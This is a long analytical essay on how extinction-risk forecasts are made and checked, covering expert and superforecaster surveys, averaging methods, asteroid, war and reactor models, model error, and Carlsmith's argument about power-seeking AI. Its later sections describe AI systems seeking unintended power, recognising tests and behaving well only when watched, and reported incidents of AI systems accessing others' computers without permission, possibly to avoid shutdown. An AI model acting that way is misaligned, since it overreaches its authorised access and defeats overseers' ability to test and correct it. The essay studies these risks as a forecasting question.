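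Karger said the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Their estimates may change less than the public's did, since many of the experts had settled views beforehand and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But the AI experts' median was only about eight times the superforecasters'. If the format changed either group's estimates by even one ten-thousandth of the factor by which it changed the public's, the shift would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

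The institute had already planned more work on small probabilities. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat a very small chance as zero, but give it too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it. A survey about extinction asks them to think about such a chance. The institute intended to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they judge such probabilities accurately in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer. It was also trying out comparisons, asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. Karger's later result suggests that such comparisons need care, because the choice of events to compare may determine much of the answer people give.

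Forecasters can also misread the definition of extinction. A commenter on Morris's post pointed out that the XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors requires the death of 99.99994% of humanity. He suspected that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave 80 million to 800,000 people alive. If he is right, some of the probability they gave to extinction belongs to extreme catastrophe.

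### The surveys of AI researchers

Many of the figures in public debate come from AI Impacts, a group that has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish on machine learning. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group invited researchers by email and accepted answers between 12 June and 3 August. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. Each person saw only a random selection of the questions.

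One question in the survey was how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence would be, and the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Another was how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median was also 5%. A third was how likely this was to happen because humans were unable to control AI. That outcome is a special case of the previous one, so it can't be more probable, yet its median was 10%.

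AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that this may be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. That is plausible, because only 149 people answered one question and 162 the other. When nearly everyone gives a round number, a few different respondents can move the median from one round number to the next. Chance alone could therefore double or halve the headline figure.

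In the 2023 edition, wording had a clearer effect on questions about timing. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but they gave the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how people picture the two questions. No primary paper is available for the edition published in September 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed.

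With a response rate of 17%, respondents' views could differ a lot from those of everyone invited. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The share among everyone invited would be about 32% if researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the rest, and about 65% if they were half as likely. In 2023, AI Impacts checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the characteristics AI Impacts could compare, but nobody knows the opinions of the people who did not answer.

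Selection affected the XPT as well, and Karger thinks it may have worked in both directions. The experts most worried about extinction may have stayed out because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing the risk than forecasting it. He was less concerned about this because the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier surveys of experts, though those surveys could have had the same problem. Three superforecasters told him they were not interested in taking part because they thought the experts were simply wrong, so the superforecasters who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

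### Why the estimates might be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection begins long before a survey goes out. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably think it might do enormous harm. They add that among people who work on AI safety, a high "p(doom)", or probability of disaster from AI, has become a way to show commitment to the cause.

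They see a milder version among forecasters, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people prioritize extinction risk. In the XPT, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. This fits the difference between the two groups' estimates but doesn't show what caused it, since people who already thought the risk was high had more reason to go.

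Selection of this kind can't be the whole explanation, because the public also gives high estimates. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) cites one of its earlier surveys, in which Americans gave a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100. That is five times the XPT experts' 3% and more than seven times the 2% that the institute's college graduates gave in the same format. Two surveys of the public can therefore differ nearly as much as the experts and the superforecasters do.

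Misplaced modesty also produces high estimates. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. That is 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. This habit inflates estimates of any rare event, especially when the person knows little about the subject.

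Errors also spread when people borrow each other's numbers. According to titotal, if a prominent thinker puts a new danger at 5%, others will cluster around 5% and their agreement will look independent. Karger saw some of this in the XPT. An expert would base a forecast on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster would reply that the book was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster who is unsure of the right probability gets her best expected score by reporting the mean of the values she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they argue that she should report the higher end of her range because the logarithmic score penalises underestimates so heavily. Suppose she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The mean is 2.2%.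 Reporting either the top of the range, 10%, or the median, 0.1%, would worsen her expected logarithmic score by 0.048.

They put this more exactly in a footnote, where they say the rule rewards her for reporting the mean when her "true belief" might be better described by the median. The choice matters because the mean here is 22 times the median. But the mean doesn't seem inflated. If someone picked one of five urns at random, and the share of red balls in them ran from 0.001% to 10% as above, the chance of drawing a red ball would be 2.2%, and anyone who set betting odds by the median of 0.1% would be making a mistake. The mean does depend almost entirely on the highest value she takes seriously, so an error in that value would change her answer almost in proportion. The scoring rule itself can have little direct influence on extinction forecasts, because anyone alive to score them could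 only reward low ones.

### Why they might be too low

Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that forecasters might also underestimate the risk. They find the reasons for this less persuasive, and set them aside because people who use high estimates to justify restrictions on AI have to defend those estimates. That may be a fair rule for deciding who owes the public an argument, but it isn't evidence about whether 3% is too high or too low.

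Rounding is the simplest cause of underestimates. Morris notes that people often ignore very unlikely events. A forecaster who treats every chance below 1% as zero changes each estimate only slightly, but the omissions add up. If ten independent dangers each have a 0.5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 4.9%, but she would put it at zero.

Attachment to the status quo pushes estimates in the same direction. titotal lists normalcy bias, which leads people to expect the future to resemble the present and to ignore warnings of natural disasters, and the ostrich effect, in which people avoid information that might lead them to a distressing belief. Both biases should be strong for extinction, since it has not happened in anyone's lifetime and few beliefs are more distressing.

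Stating a high number can also damage a person's reputation. A scientist who publicly gives extinction a 20% chance may look like a crank to colleagues and funders for as long as nothing happens, while one who says 0.1% would face no critics if extinction happened. Officials and company employees have further reasons to sound calm. According to Karger, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI, and then put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%. Her answer shows how hard it is to correct for this pressure, because she was apparently understating her view and still gave a figure five times the median of the XPT's AI experts.

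Forecasters may also leave out causes that nobody has thought of. A scientist adding up the threats to humanity in 1930 could have included asteroids, volcanoes and natural disease, but would have had no reason to include nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or advanced AI, which dominate the list today. Anyone who calculates a total from known causes needs to add something for the unknown ones, but has no data for deciding how much.

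Breaking an event into stages can lower an estimate too. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages and had a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to 1.6%. But a candidate who has survived three stages has shown strengths that help with the fourth. With an 80% chance at each stage, given success so far, the total would have been 26%. titotal makes the same point about AI, where forecasters often multiply the chances that someone builds a dangerous system, that people lose control of it, and so on. This method can be valid, but setting each chance a little too low makes the total much too low.

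There is no reason to expect the upward and downward errors to cancel. Most of them have not been measured. The institute measured one, the effect of format with examples, which is larger than the whole range from 0.01% to 50%.

### One number from five forecasters

Surveys rarely publish every answer, so somebody has to choose which average to report. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, 0.5%, 3%, 10% and 50%. The mean is their sum divided by five, or 12.7%, while the median is the middle answer, 3%.

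Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

odds = (0.0001 × 0.00503 × 0.0309 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/5) = 0.0177, so p = 0.0177 / 1.0177 = 1.7%

The same five opinions therefore support a headline of 12.7%, 3% or 1.7%. The averages also react differently when one forecaster changes her mind.

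| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five estimates | 12.7% | 3% | 1.7% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 20.7% | 3% | 2.7% |
| The lowest falls from 0.01% to 1 in 100 million | 12.7% | 3% | 0.28% |
| The lowest falls to 0% | 12.7% | 3% | 0% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimate and hardly changes with how confident the sceptics are. The geometric mean of odds responds to both high and low estimates, but a single answer of zero makes it zero, whatever the other four people believe. The median stays the same however extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, so it is a safe choice if those estimates are careless but a poor one if the people who gave them know something.

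Each average suits a different view of the disagreement. If one of the five is right and nobody knows which, the mean is the correct probability, for the same reason as with the urns. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles every forecaster's odds of extinction, the geometric mean doubles too, whether they update before or after the averaging. The ordinary mean gives 18.3% if they update first and 22.5% if the averaging comes first.

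The median estimates for separate causes of extinction don't necessarily add up to the median estimate for extinction from any cause. If three forecasters put the risk from AI at 1%, 5% and 0%, and the risk from all other causes at 5%, 1% and 0%, the median is 1% for each. But their totals are 6%, 6% and 0%, so the median for extinction from any cause is 6%. Subtracting a survey's median for AI from its median for all causes can therefore give a badly wrong figure for everything else.

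The choice of average matters more when the answers vary widely. In a survey that titotal describes, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The mean of those two extremes is 5%, and the geometric mean of their odds is about one in a million. From the survey that Rethink Priorities cites, a newspaper could accurately report either that the typical American's estimate was 15% or that the most common answer was about 1%.

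Narayanan and Kapoor point out that averaging forecasts does not remove an error the forecasters share. In a sample of 912 people, chance has little effect on the median, but the median fell by a factor of 750,000 when the institute changed the question. Asking another thousand people for percentages would probably have produced a median of 5% again.

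## Can models, smaller disasters and near misses be checked instead?

When a forecaster calculates a probability from a model instead of simply stating it, other people can test the parts of her reasoning and find errors without waiting for the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of extinction from AI, but accept that this method works for asteroids. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they explain that we have observed thousands of small impacts, can work out from them how often large ones should happen, and can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. They call this an exception, possible only because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event.

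### Counting asteroids before they hit

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, calculated how often Earth is hit by an asteroid more than 140 metres across, which is large enough to devastate a region. They began with a model of the asteroids near Earth that corrects telescope surveys for the objects they miss. From this they generated five million imaginary asteroids and used a NASA orbit calculator to follow each one for 150 years. Three of them hit Earth, so the chance for a single asteroid is

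3 / (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 × 10⁻⁹ per year

They estimate that about 22,800 real asteroids are this large. Together these give a yearly chance of about 9 in 100,000, or 0.7% by 2100.

Three hits is a small sample. Nugent and colleagues add or remove one hit to get a rough range of 6 to 12 in 100,000. A standard 95% interval for a count of three is much wider, at about 2 to 27 in 100,000. But other people have estimated the same frequency by different methods. The estimates that Nugent and colleagues collect run from 1 to 50 in 100,000 and show no clear trend since 1941, although astronomers have found far more asteroids in that time. Nugent and colleagues infer from this that surveys are unlikely to have missed a large group of asteroids on unfamiliar orbits, except possibly objects from outside the solar system.

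Astronomers can check this part of the estimate because they can see a large asteroid before it hits. They can predict its position, look again, and correct the calculated orbit if they were wrong. They can also rule out particular objects. No known asteroid has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth, and Nugent and colleagues say that excluding known asteroids would reduce the probability by 38% to 55%.

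This is better evidence than an extrapolation from small impacts, which can go wrong even in a purely physical system. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) cites estimates that a simple extrapolation may overstate the number of asteroids between tens and hundreds of metres across by up to a factor of three. Estimates of how often objects about ten metres across hit Earth differ about tenfold between records of fireballs in the atmosphere and models based on telescope surveys. *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (2025) confirmed the mismatch and found no evidence that asteroids recently torn apart by gravity explain it. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) still describes the cause as unresolved.

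To estimate the probability of extinction, a forecaster needs more than an impact frequency, even a perfect one. According to the 2011 paper, objects more than a kilometre across, which could cause a global catastrophe, hit Earth about once every 700,000 years. That implies roughly a 0.01% chance of an impact by 2100. The forecaster also needs the chance that people fail to deflect the asteroid and the chance that the impact then kills everyone. titotal points out that we have no reliable way to estimate whether humanity would manage to deflect an asteroid. NASA's DART mission showed in 2022 that a spacecraft can nudge an asteroid about 150 metres across, but that was a single test on a small asteroid.

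Researchers know still less about the effects of a very large impact. Dust might block enough sunlight to stop photosynthesis, but researchers have little data to test their models, so they use past impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests as substitutes. So even for asteroids, only the frequency of impacts is well supported.

### How large could a war get?

Nobody can see a large war years before it arrives, so forecasters have to extrapolate from smaller ones. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, an average of one every 1.91 years. He found that the sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). He estimated α at 1.53, with a standard error of 0.07. The chance that a war has more than x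 deaths is then proportional to x^(−0.53), so wars above a threshold ten times as high are only about 3.4 times as rare.

If this pattern stays constant, there is a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, which killed about 16.6 million people in battle. Clauset also extended the forecast to wars far deadlier than any on record and, according to Nautilus, found a median wait of 1,339 years for one with a billion battle deaths.

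We can extend the same curve to eight billion battle deaths, about the world's population. Clauset doesn't do this, and the following figures come from a simple calculation using his published estimates.

| Assumption about wars larger than any on record | Chance per century of eight billion deaths |
|---|---|
| The power law continues, with α = 1.46 | 4.5% |
| The power law continues, with α = 1.53 | 1.7% |
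| The power law continues, with α = 1.60 | 0.7% |
| α = 1.53, but each extra billion deaths divides the chance by a further 2.7 | 0.0006% |
| No war can kill more than half of humanity | 0% |

The top three rows differ only by one standard error in α. The fourth row barely changes the curve in the range of actual wars, lowering the chance of another Second World War by less than 2%, but it makes extinction about 3,000 times less likely. We could not determine which row is right from any record of past wars.

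Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, deal with the upper limit directly. They collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and found a tail so heavy that the average death toll would be infinite if the pattern continued for ever. That is impossible, because a war can't kill more people than there are. They therefore transformed each death toll Y using a lower threshold L and an upper limit H, the world population of 7.2 billion:

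Z = L − H ln[(H − Y) / (H − L)]

When a war's death toll, Y, is far below the world population, H, the transformed toll, Z, is almost the same as Y. As Y approaches H, Z grows without limit, so researchers can fit a heavy-tailed curve with no upper limit to Z and then convert the results back into deaths.

With past death tolls scaled up to today's population, this method gives an average of 37 million deaths for conflicts above 145,000 deaths. A simple average of the same tolls is about half that, 18 million. Raising the limit to nine billion people raises the method's estimate only to 40 million. Cirillo and Taleb make a good case that a simple average of past wars understates how deadly future ones will be.

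The method is much less reliable for extinction. On the fitted curve, about one in 930 of these large conflicts would kill more than 90% of humanity, and about one in 2,900 would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Nearly a third of the wars that killed more than 90% of humanity would therefore kill almost everyone. The deadliest conflict in the data killed 19% of the world's population, so this ratio comes from the shape of the logarithm.

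A better understanding of how wars grow might justify choosing one curve over another. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) models each year's deaths as the previous year's multiplied by an escalation factor. In civil wars since 1946, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise from one year to the next was about as likely as a fall of the same size, but very large civil wars tended to calm down. The researchers found no such tendency in wars between states, though their yearly data include only 18 that lasted more than a year. If wars between states also calm down at some size that none has yet reached, the tail is thinner than the power law implies. The researchers conclude that escalation makes the final size of any war enormously uncertain.

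The pattern may also have changed since 1945, which would make the older wars a poor guide. Clauset found that his constant model produces a stretch as peaceful as 1940 to 2003 in 62% of simulations. The low rate of large wars would have to last about another 100 years to be strong evidence of a change. Human Progress' *A new entry in the decline of war debate* describes a reply that measures deaths relative to world population and rejects the constant model once civil wars are included. Clauset objects that world population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always makes violence seem to decline. Such a decline would mean that each person is less likely to die in a war, but it would not show how large the largest war could be.

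The slope can also change over time. titotal describes data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which follow a power law across three orders of magnitude. Extending that line by another seven orders of magnitude gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over seven orders of magnitude the difference between those two exponents changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion. Extrapolating from small epidemics to one that kills everyone has the same weakness.

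### Reactor safety studies and the accidents that followed

Engineers have also had to estimate the chance of accidents that had not yet happened. For a reactor safety study, they list the ways that pumps, valves, power supplies and operators can fail. They estimate how often each failure happens, largely from operating records, and combine these estimates to get the yearly chance that the core melts. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated this chance at about 1 in 20,000 for each reactor.

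By early 2011, the world's nuclear power stations had been running for about 14,500 reactor-years. The predicted rate implied 0.7 core melts in that time, but by the end of that March there had been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If all five were independent, the chance of seeing that many at the predicted rate was 0.1%. But a single tsunami caused the three at Fukushima. Counting those as one accident leaves three independent accidents, and the chance of seeing that many is about 4%.

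The 1975 study was also based on two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American power stations had one core melt in roughly their first 4,000 reactor-years, while the study's rate predicted 0.2. Even if that rate was right, there was about an 18% chance of at least one melt, so this record alone can't show that the prediction was wrong. Worldwide, the study's figure looks several times too low, though we can't be sure how much of the gap is due to reactors it didn't cover.

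Fukushima shows how such a calculation can be wrong even if every failure rate in it is accurate. The flood disabled backup power for several reactors at once. Multiplying the failure probabilities together, as if the failures were independent, makes that outcome look almost impossible. Analysts can add floods to the next study, but they can't add dangers they haven't thought of. They still had hundreds of reactors to observe and survivors to count the accidents, while people who model human extinction have neither.

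### Near misses in nuclear war

There has been no nuclear war between states with large arsenals, so forecasters often look to near misses. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. The yearly chance of war from such incidents is

near misses per year × chance that a near miss leads to war

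Historians can count near misses, except those that governments keep secret, but they can't observe how likely each one was to lead to war. Suppose they agree on ten serious cases in 50 years. If each had a 1% chance of leading to war, the yearly risk was 0.2%, and if that risk continued, the chance of war by 2100 would be 14%. If each had a 10% chance, the yearly risk was 2%, and the chance by 2100 would be 78%. None of the ten led to war, but this favours the lower figure by only 2.6 to 1.

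Experts also disagree about what a near miss shows. Petrov's decision can be read as evidence that people in the system catch its mistakes, or that peace once depended on one man's judgement. A market in near misses, proposed on an internet forum as an alternative to Hanson's refuge tickets, would help traders predict how many incidents there will be, but not how often one ends in war.

In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed methods for analysing this risk. It did not offer a probability, and stressed how much any estimate depends on expert judgement because direct evidence is so scarce. Near misses can still help governments find weaknesses, such as a warning system that often gives false alarms, even if the total risk is unknown.

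### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations assume that the model behind them is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the number it produces. They call this mistake a flaw in the argument, and it is also known as model error. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

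P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose it says one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument fails, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

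A 1 in 1,000 chance of failure isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible failures into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he calculated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars probe when a calculation went wrong because two pieces of software used different units.

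Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, for example, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of it. One influential study used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

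Tegmark and Bostrom criticised this kind of safety argument after the collider had been running for five years. They said it ignored that we could only have observed a planet that survived. Ord and colleagues treat this as a demonstrated flaw that experts had missed. But if Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, Tegmark and Bostrom were partly mistaken, because our survival was better evidence than they thought. Either way, experts had overlooked a serious question about the argument.

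Using several independent arguments can reduce the danger of relying on a flawed one. A 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva argued that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate, and that any that didn't should keep their electric charge, which would make them harmless. It also argued that if both claims were wrong, dangerous black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the real chance is probably higher.

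Michelangelo Mangano, one of the study's two authors, spoke at a conference of a disaster probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The 2017 paper objects that such a small figure is not robust, because the chance that it is wrong is far greater than the chance of disaster it gives. That seems right, so a forecaster should read 10⁻⁴⁰ as the probability of disaster under the physicists' theory, rather than as the overall probability that the Earth will be destroyed.

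The weakness of the formula is that nobody can measure P(X|not A). In the example above, the answer depends almost entirely on it.

| Risk if the argument fails | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A failed safety argument doesn't make a disaster likely. If a proof that dropping a pencil is harmless contained a mistake, we would have no more reason to fear the pencil. Ord and colleagues make a similar point, and say that the possibility of a flawed argument is a concern where there is a plausible way for the disaster to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical. They say that a forecaster who allows for model error is always guessing in the end, because no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is.

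The formula is still useful because it shows how confident someone must be in an argument to hold an extreme view. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure of an argument that AI cannot cause extinction, and would put the risk at 10% if the argument failed. Her overall estimate should be 0.5%, which is higher than the superforecasters' median in the XPT. Allowing for model error also lowers very high estimates. Someone who is 90% sure of an argument that extinction is certain, and would otherwise say 3%, should say about 90%.

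Ord and colleagues suggest testing a model on smaller, more common disasters when it also predicts those. This can expose a bad model, but passing the test is weak evidence because two models can give similar predictions for every disaster we have seen and still give extinction probabilities that differ 3,000-fold, as in the fourth row of the war table.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to calculate AI risk from separate parts is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power their designers never meant them to have. Carlsmith breaks the argument into steps and gives each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

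| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Can people test it? |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand power, and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | Yes |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Yes |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | In part |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Only once it happens |
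| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | No |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No, it is largely a judgement of value |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 5.1%. With low and high values for each step, the product ranges from about 1% to 40%. Carlsmith calls the numbers subjective and unstable, and says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

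Researchers can test the capabilities of AI systems directly, and can see from what companies build and sell whether the incentives exist. If both the capabilities and the incentives turned out to exist, Carlsmith's original probabilities for the remaining steps would give 9.9%, about double his original estimate. A forecaster could therefore double her estimate on good evidence without learning anything about whether AI would escape human control.

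The third step is harder to test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a set of claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can look for this knowledge in existing systems. If they find it, their other tests become less reliable, because a system that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. The third step also concerns systems that may be much more capable than those available to test.

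The trillion-dollar threshold would make a good forecasting question, because people would survive to measure the damage. For comparison, Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at $160 billion. But accurate forecasts of such intermediate events might not justify trust in forecasts of extinction. No one could check the fifth step, even afterwards, because no one could establish that the loss of power was permanent.

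### Does multiplying steps make the risk look too small?

Carlsmith describes three ways in which multiplying the probabilities of several steps can mislead. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already come true when they estimate the next one. Nate Silver seems to have had this problem with Donald Trump's nomination. People may also avoid giving any step a very high probability, so that each extra step lowers the product. Finally, the catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps is false, which makes the product a lower bound. Carlsmith thought that accounting for this last problem might add a percentage point or two.

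Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points increases the product from 5.1% to 12%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 1.8%. His three-step version also gives about 5%, but he deliberately made the two versions consistent, so this isn't an independent check.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a competition run by the grant-maker Future Fund, compares the two methods more directly. In its survey, 42 people gave a probability for each of Carlsmith's steps, assuming that advanced AI is invented, and a direct estimate of the overall risk from AI that nobody controls. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Multiplying produced lower estimates, but the gap was small compared with the disagreement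 among forecasters.

The essay then argues that people have overestimated the risk because they ignore how uncertain each step is. When it uses the answers to give each step a range of possible values, its best estimate falls to 1.6%. It concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The essay is right that the risk is often very low when the probabilities of the steps are uncertain. But if the steps are independent, that uncertainty doesn't reduce the probability a forecaster should bet on, for the same reason as with the urns of red balls. As a smaller example, suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the three are independent, there is a 50% chance that at least two of them are low, which makes the risk below 1%, and a one in eight chance that all three are high, which makes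 it 73%. The average over all the possibilities is 12.5%, exactly what we get by multiplying three averages of 50%.

If the steps are connected, the probability rises. In the extreme case, all three are high together or low together, and the average is 36.5% instead of 12.5%. Carlsmith's steps may well be connected in this way. If AI systems turn out to be much harder to control than people expect, a trillion-dollar disaster would be both more likely and harder to stop. Carlsmith asks people to estimate each probability assuming the earlier steps are true, which should account for the connection, but only if they adjust their later answers enough.

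### What an AI incident can tell a forecaster

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI systems, while being tested, accessed other organisations' computers without permission. After such an incident, a forecaster can use a likelihood ratio to update her credence in one of Carlsmith's steps.

Suppose she starts with Carlsmith's 40% for his third step, and thinks incidents like these are three times as likely if that step is true as if it is false. Her credence in the step should then rise to 67%. If she changes nothing else, her estimate of existential catastrophe rises from 5.1% to 8.6%. The size of that increase depends on her three-to-one ratio, which no one can check either.

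The right ratio depends partly on why the system did it. If developers had asked it to attack a practice target and it mistook a real organisation for one, the incident would show poor judgement and weak controls, but little about whether AI systems seek power. The incident would be stronger evidence of power-seeking if the system had been given an unrelated task and had gained access to avoid being shut down. Either case would appear in a list of incidents as one unauthorised intrusion.

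An incident can also lower the risk. Carlsmith expected a good number of "warning shots" before any trillion-dollar disaster. He gave that step only 65% partly because the disaster would require people to have responded inadequately to those warnings. A forecaster who sees developers fix the cause of an incident might lower her estimate for the fourth step and raise it for the third. If she sees them carry on as before, she might raise both.

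Deaths from AI are even less useful than intrusions for estimating extinction risk. titotal notes that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that a trend line would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. That line would be based on today's AI systems, while people who worry about extinction have later ones in mind.

A list of incidents also leaves out the tests in which nothing happened. Ten incidents in a thousand tests would suggest a much higher rate than ten in a million, and a rise from one year to the next might mean only that developers ran more tests or disclosed more of the results. If developers published the number of comparable tests alongside the incidents, a forecaster could see whether incidents were becoming more frequent with each generation of systems. She would still have to guess Carlsmith's fifth probability, because incidents that people brought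 under control can't show how often people would fail to control one.

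## Does accuracy on short-run questions carry over to extinction risk?

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk, but a forecaster's record on questions that resolve within a year or two might show whether to trust her estimates for 2100. Superforecasters earned their name through their accuracy, almost entirely on short-run questions. In one public competition that ran for six years, the average question stayed open for 214 days. When the XPT began in 2022, the year 2100 was about 130 times that far away.

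Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-run events that would point to the long-run outcome are hard to find. The XPT was partly an attempt to deal with these problems. Its organisers asked the same people about the next few years and about the rest of the century, so that researchers could later compare the two sets of answers.

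### 169 forecasters and four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of the participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts, mostly in AI, nuclear weapons, climate, disease or extinction risk generally. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, then refined the numbers and their written reasons in teams. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, because the outcomes were too far off to score.

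Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median estimates by cause. The last column divides the first figure by the second.

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophes for each extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 560 |
| Non-anthropogenic causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 12 |
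| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 9 |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. Astral Codex Ten suggests this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. The pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that a longer discussion could spread dangerous information.

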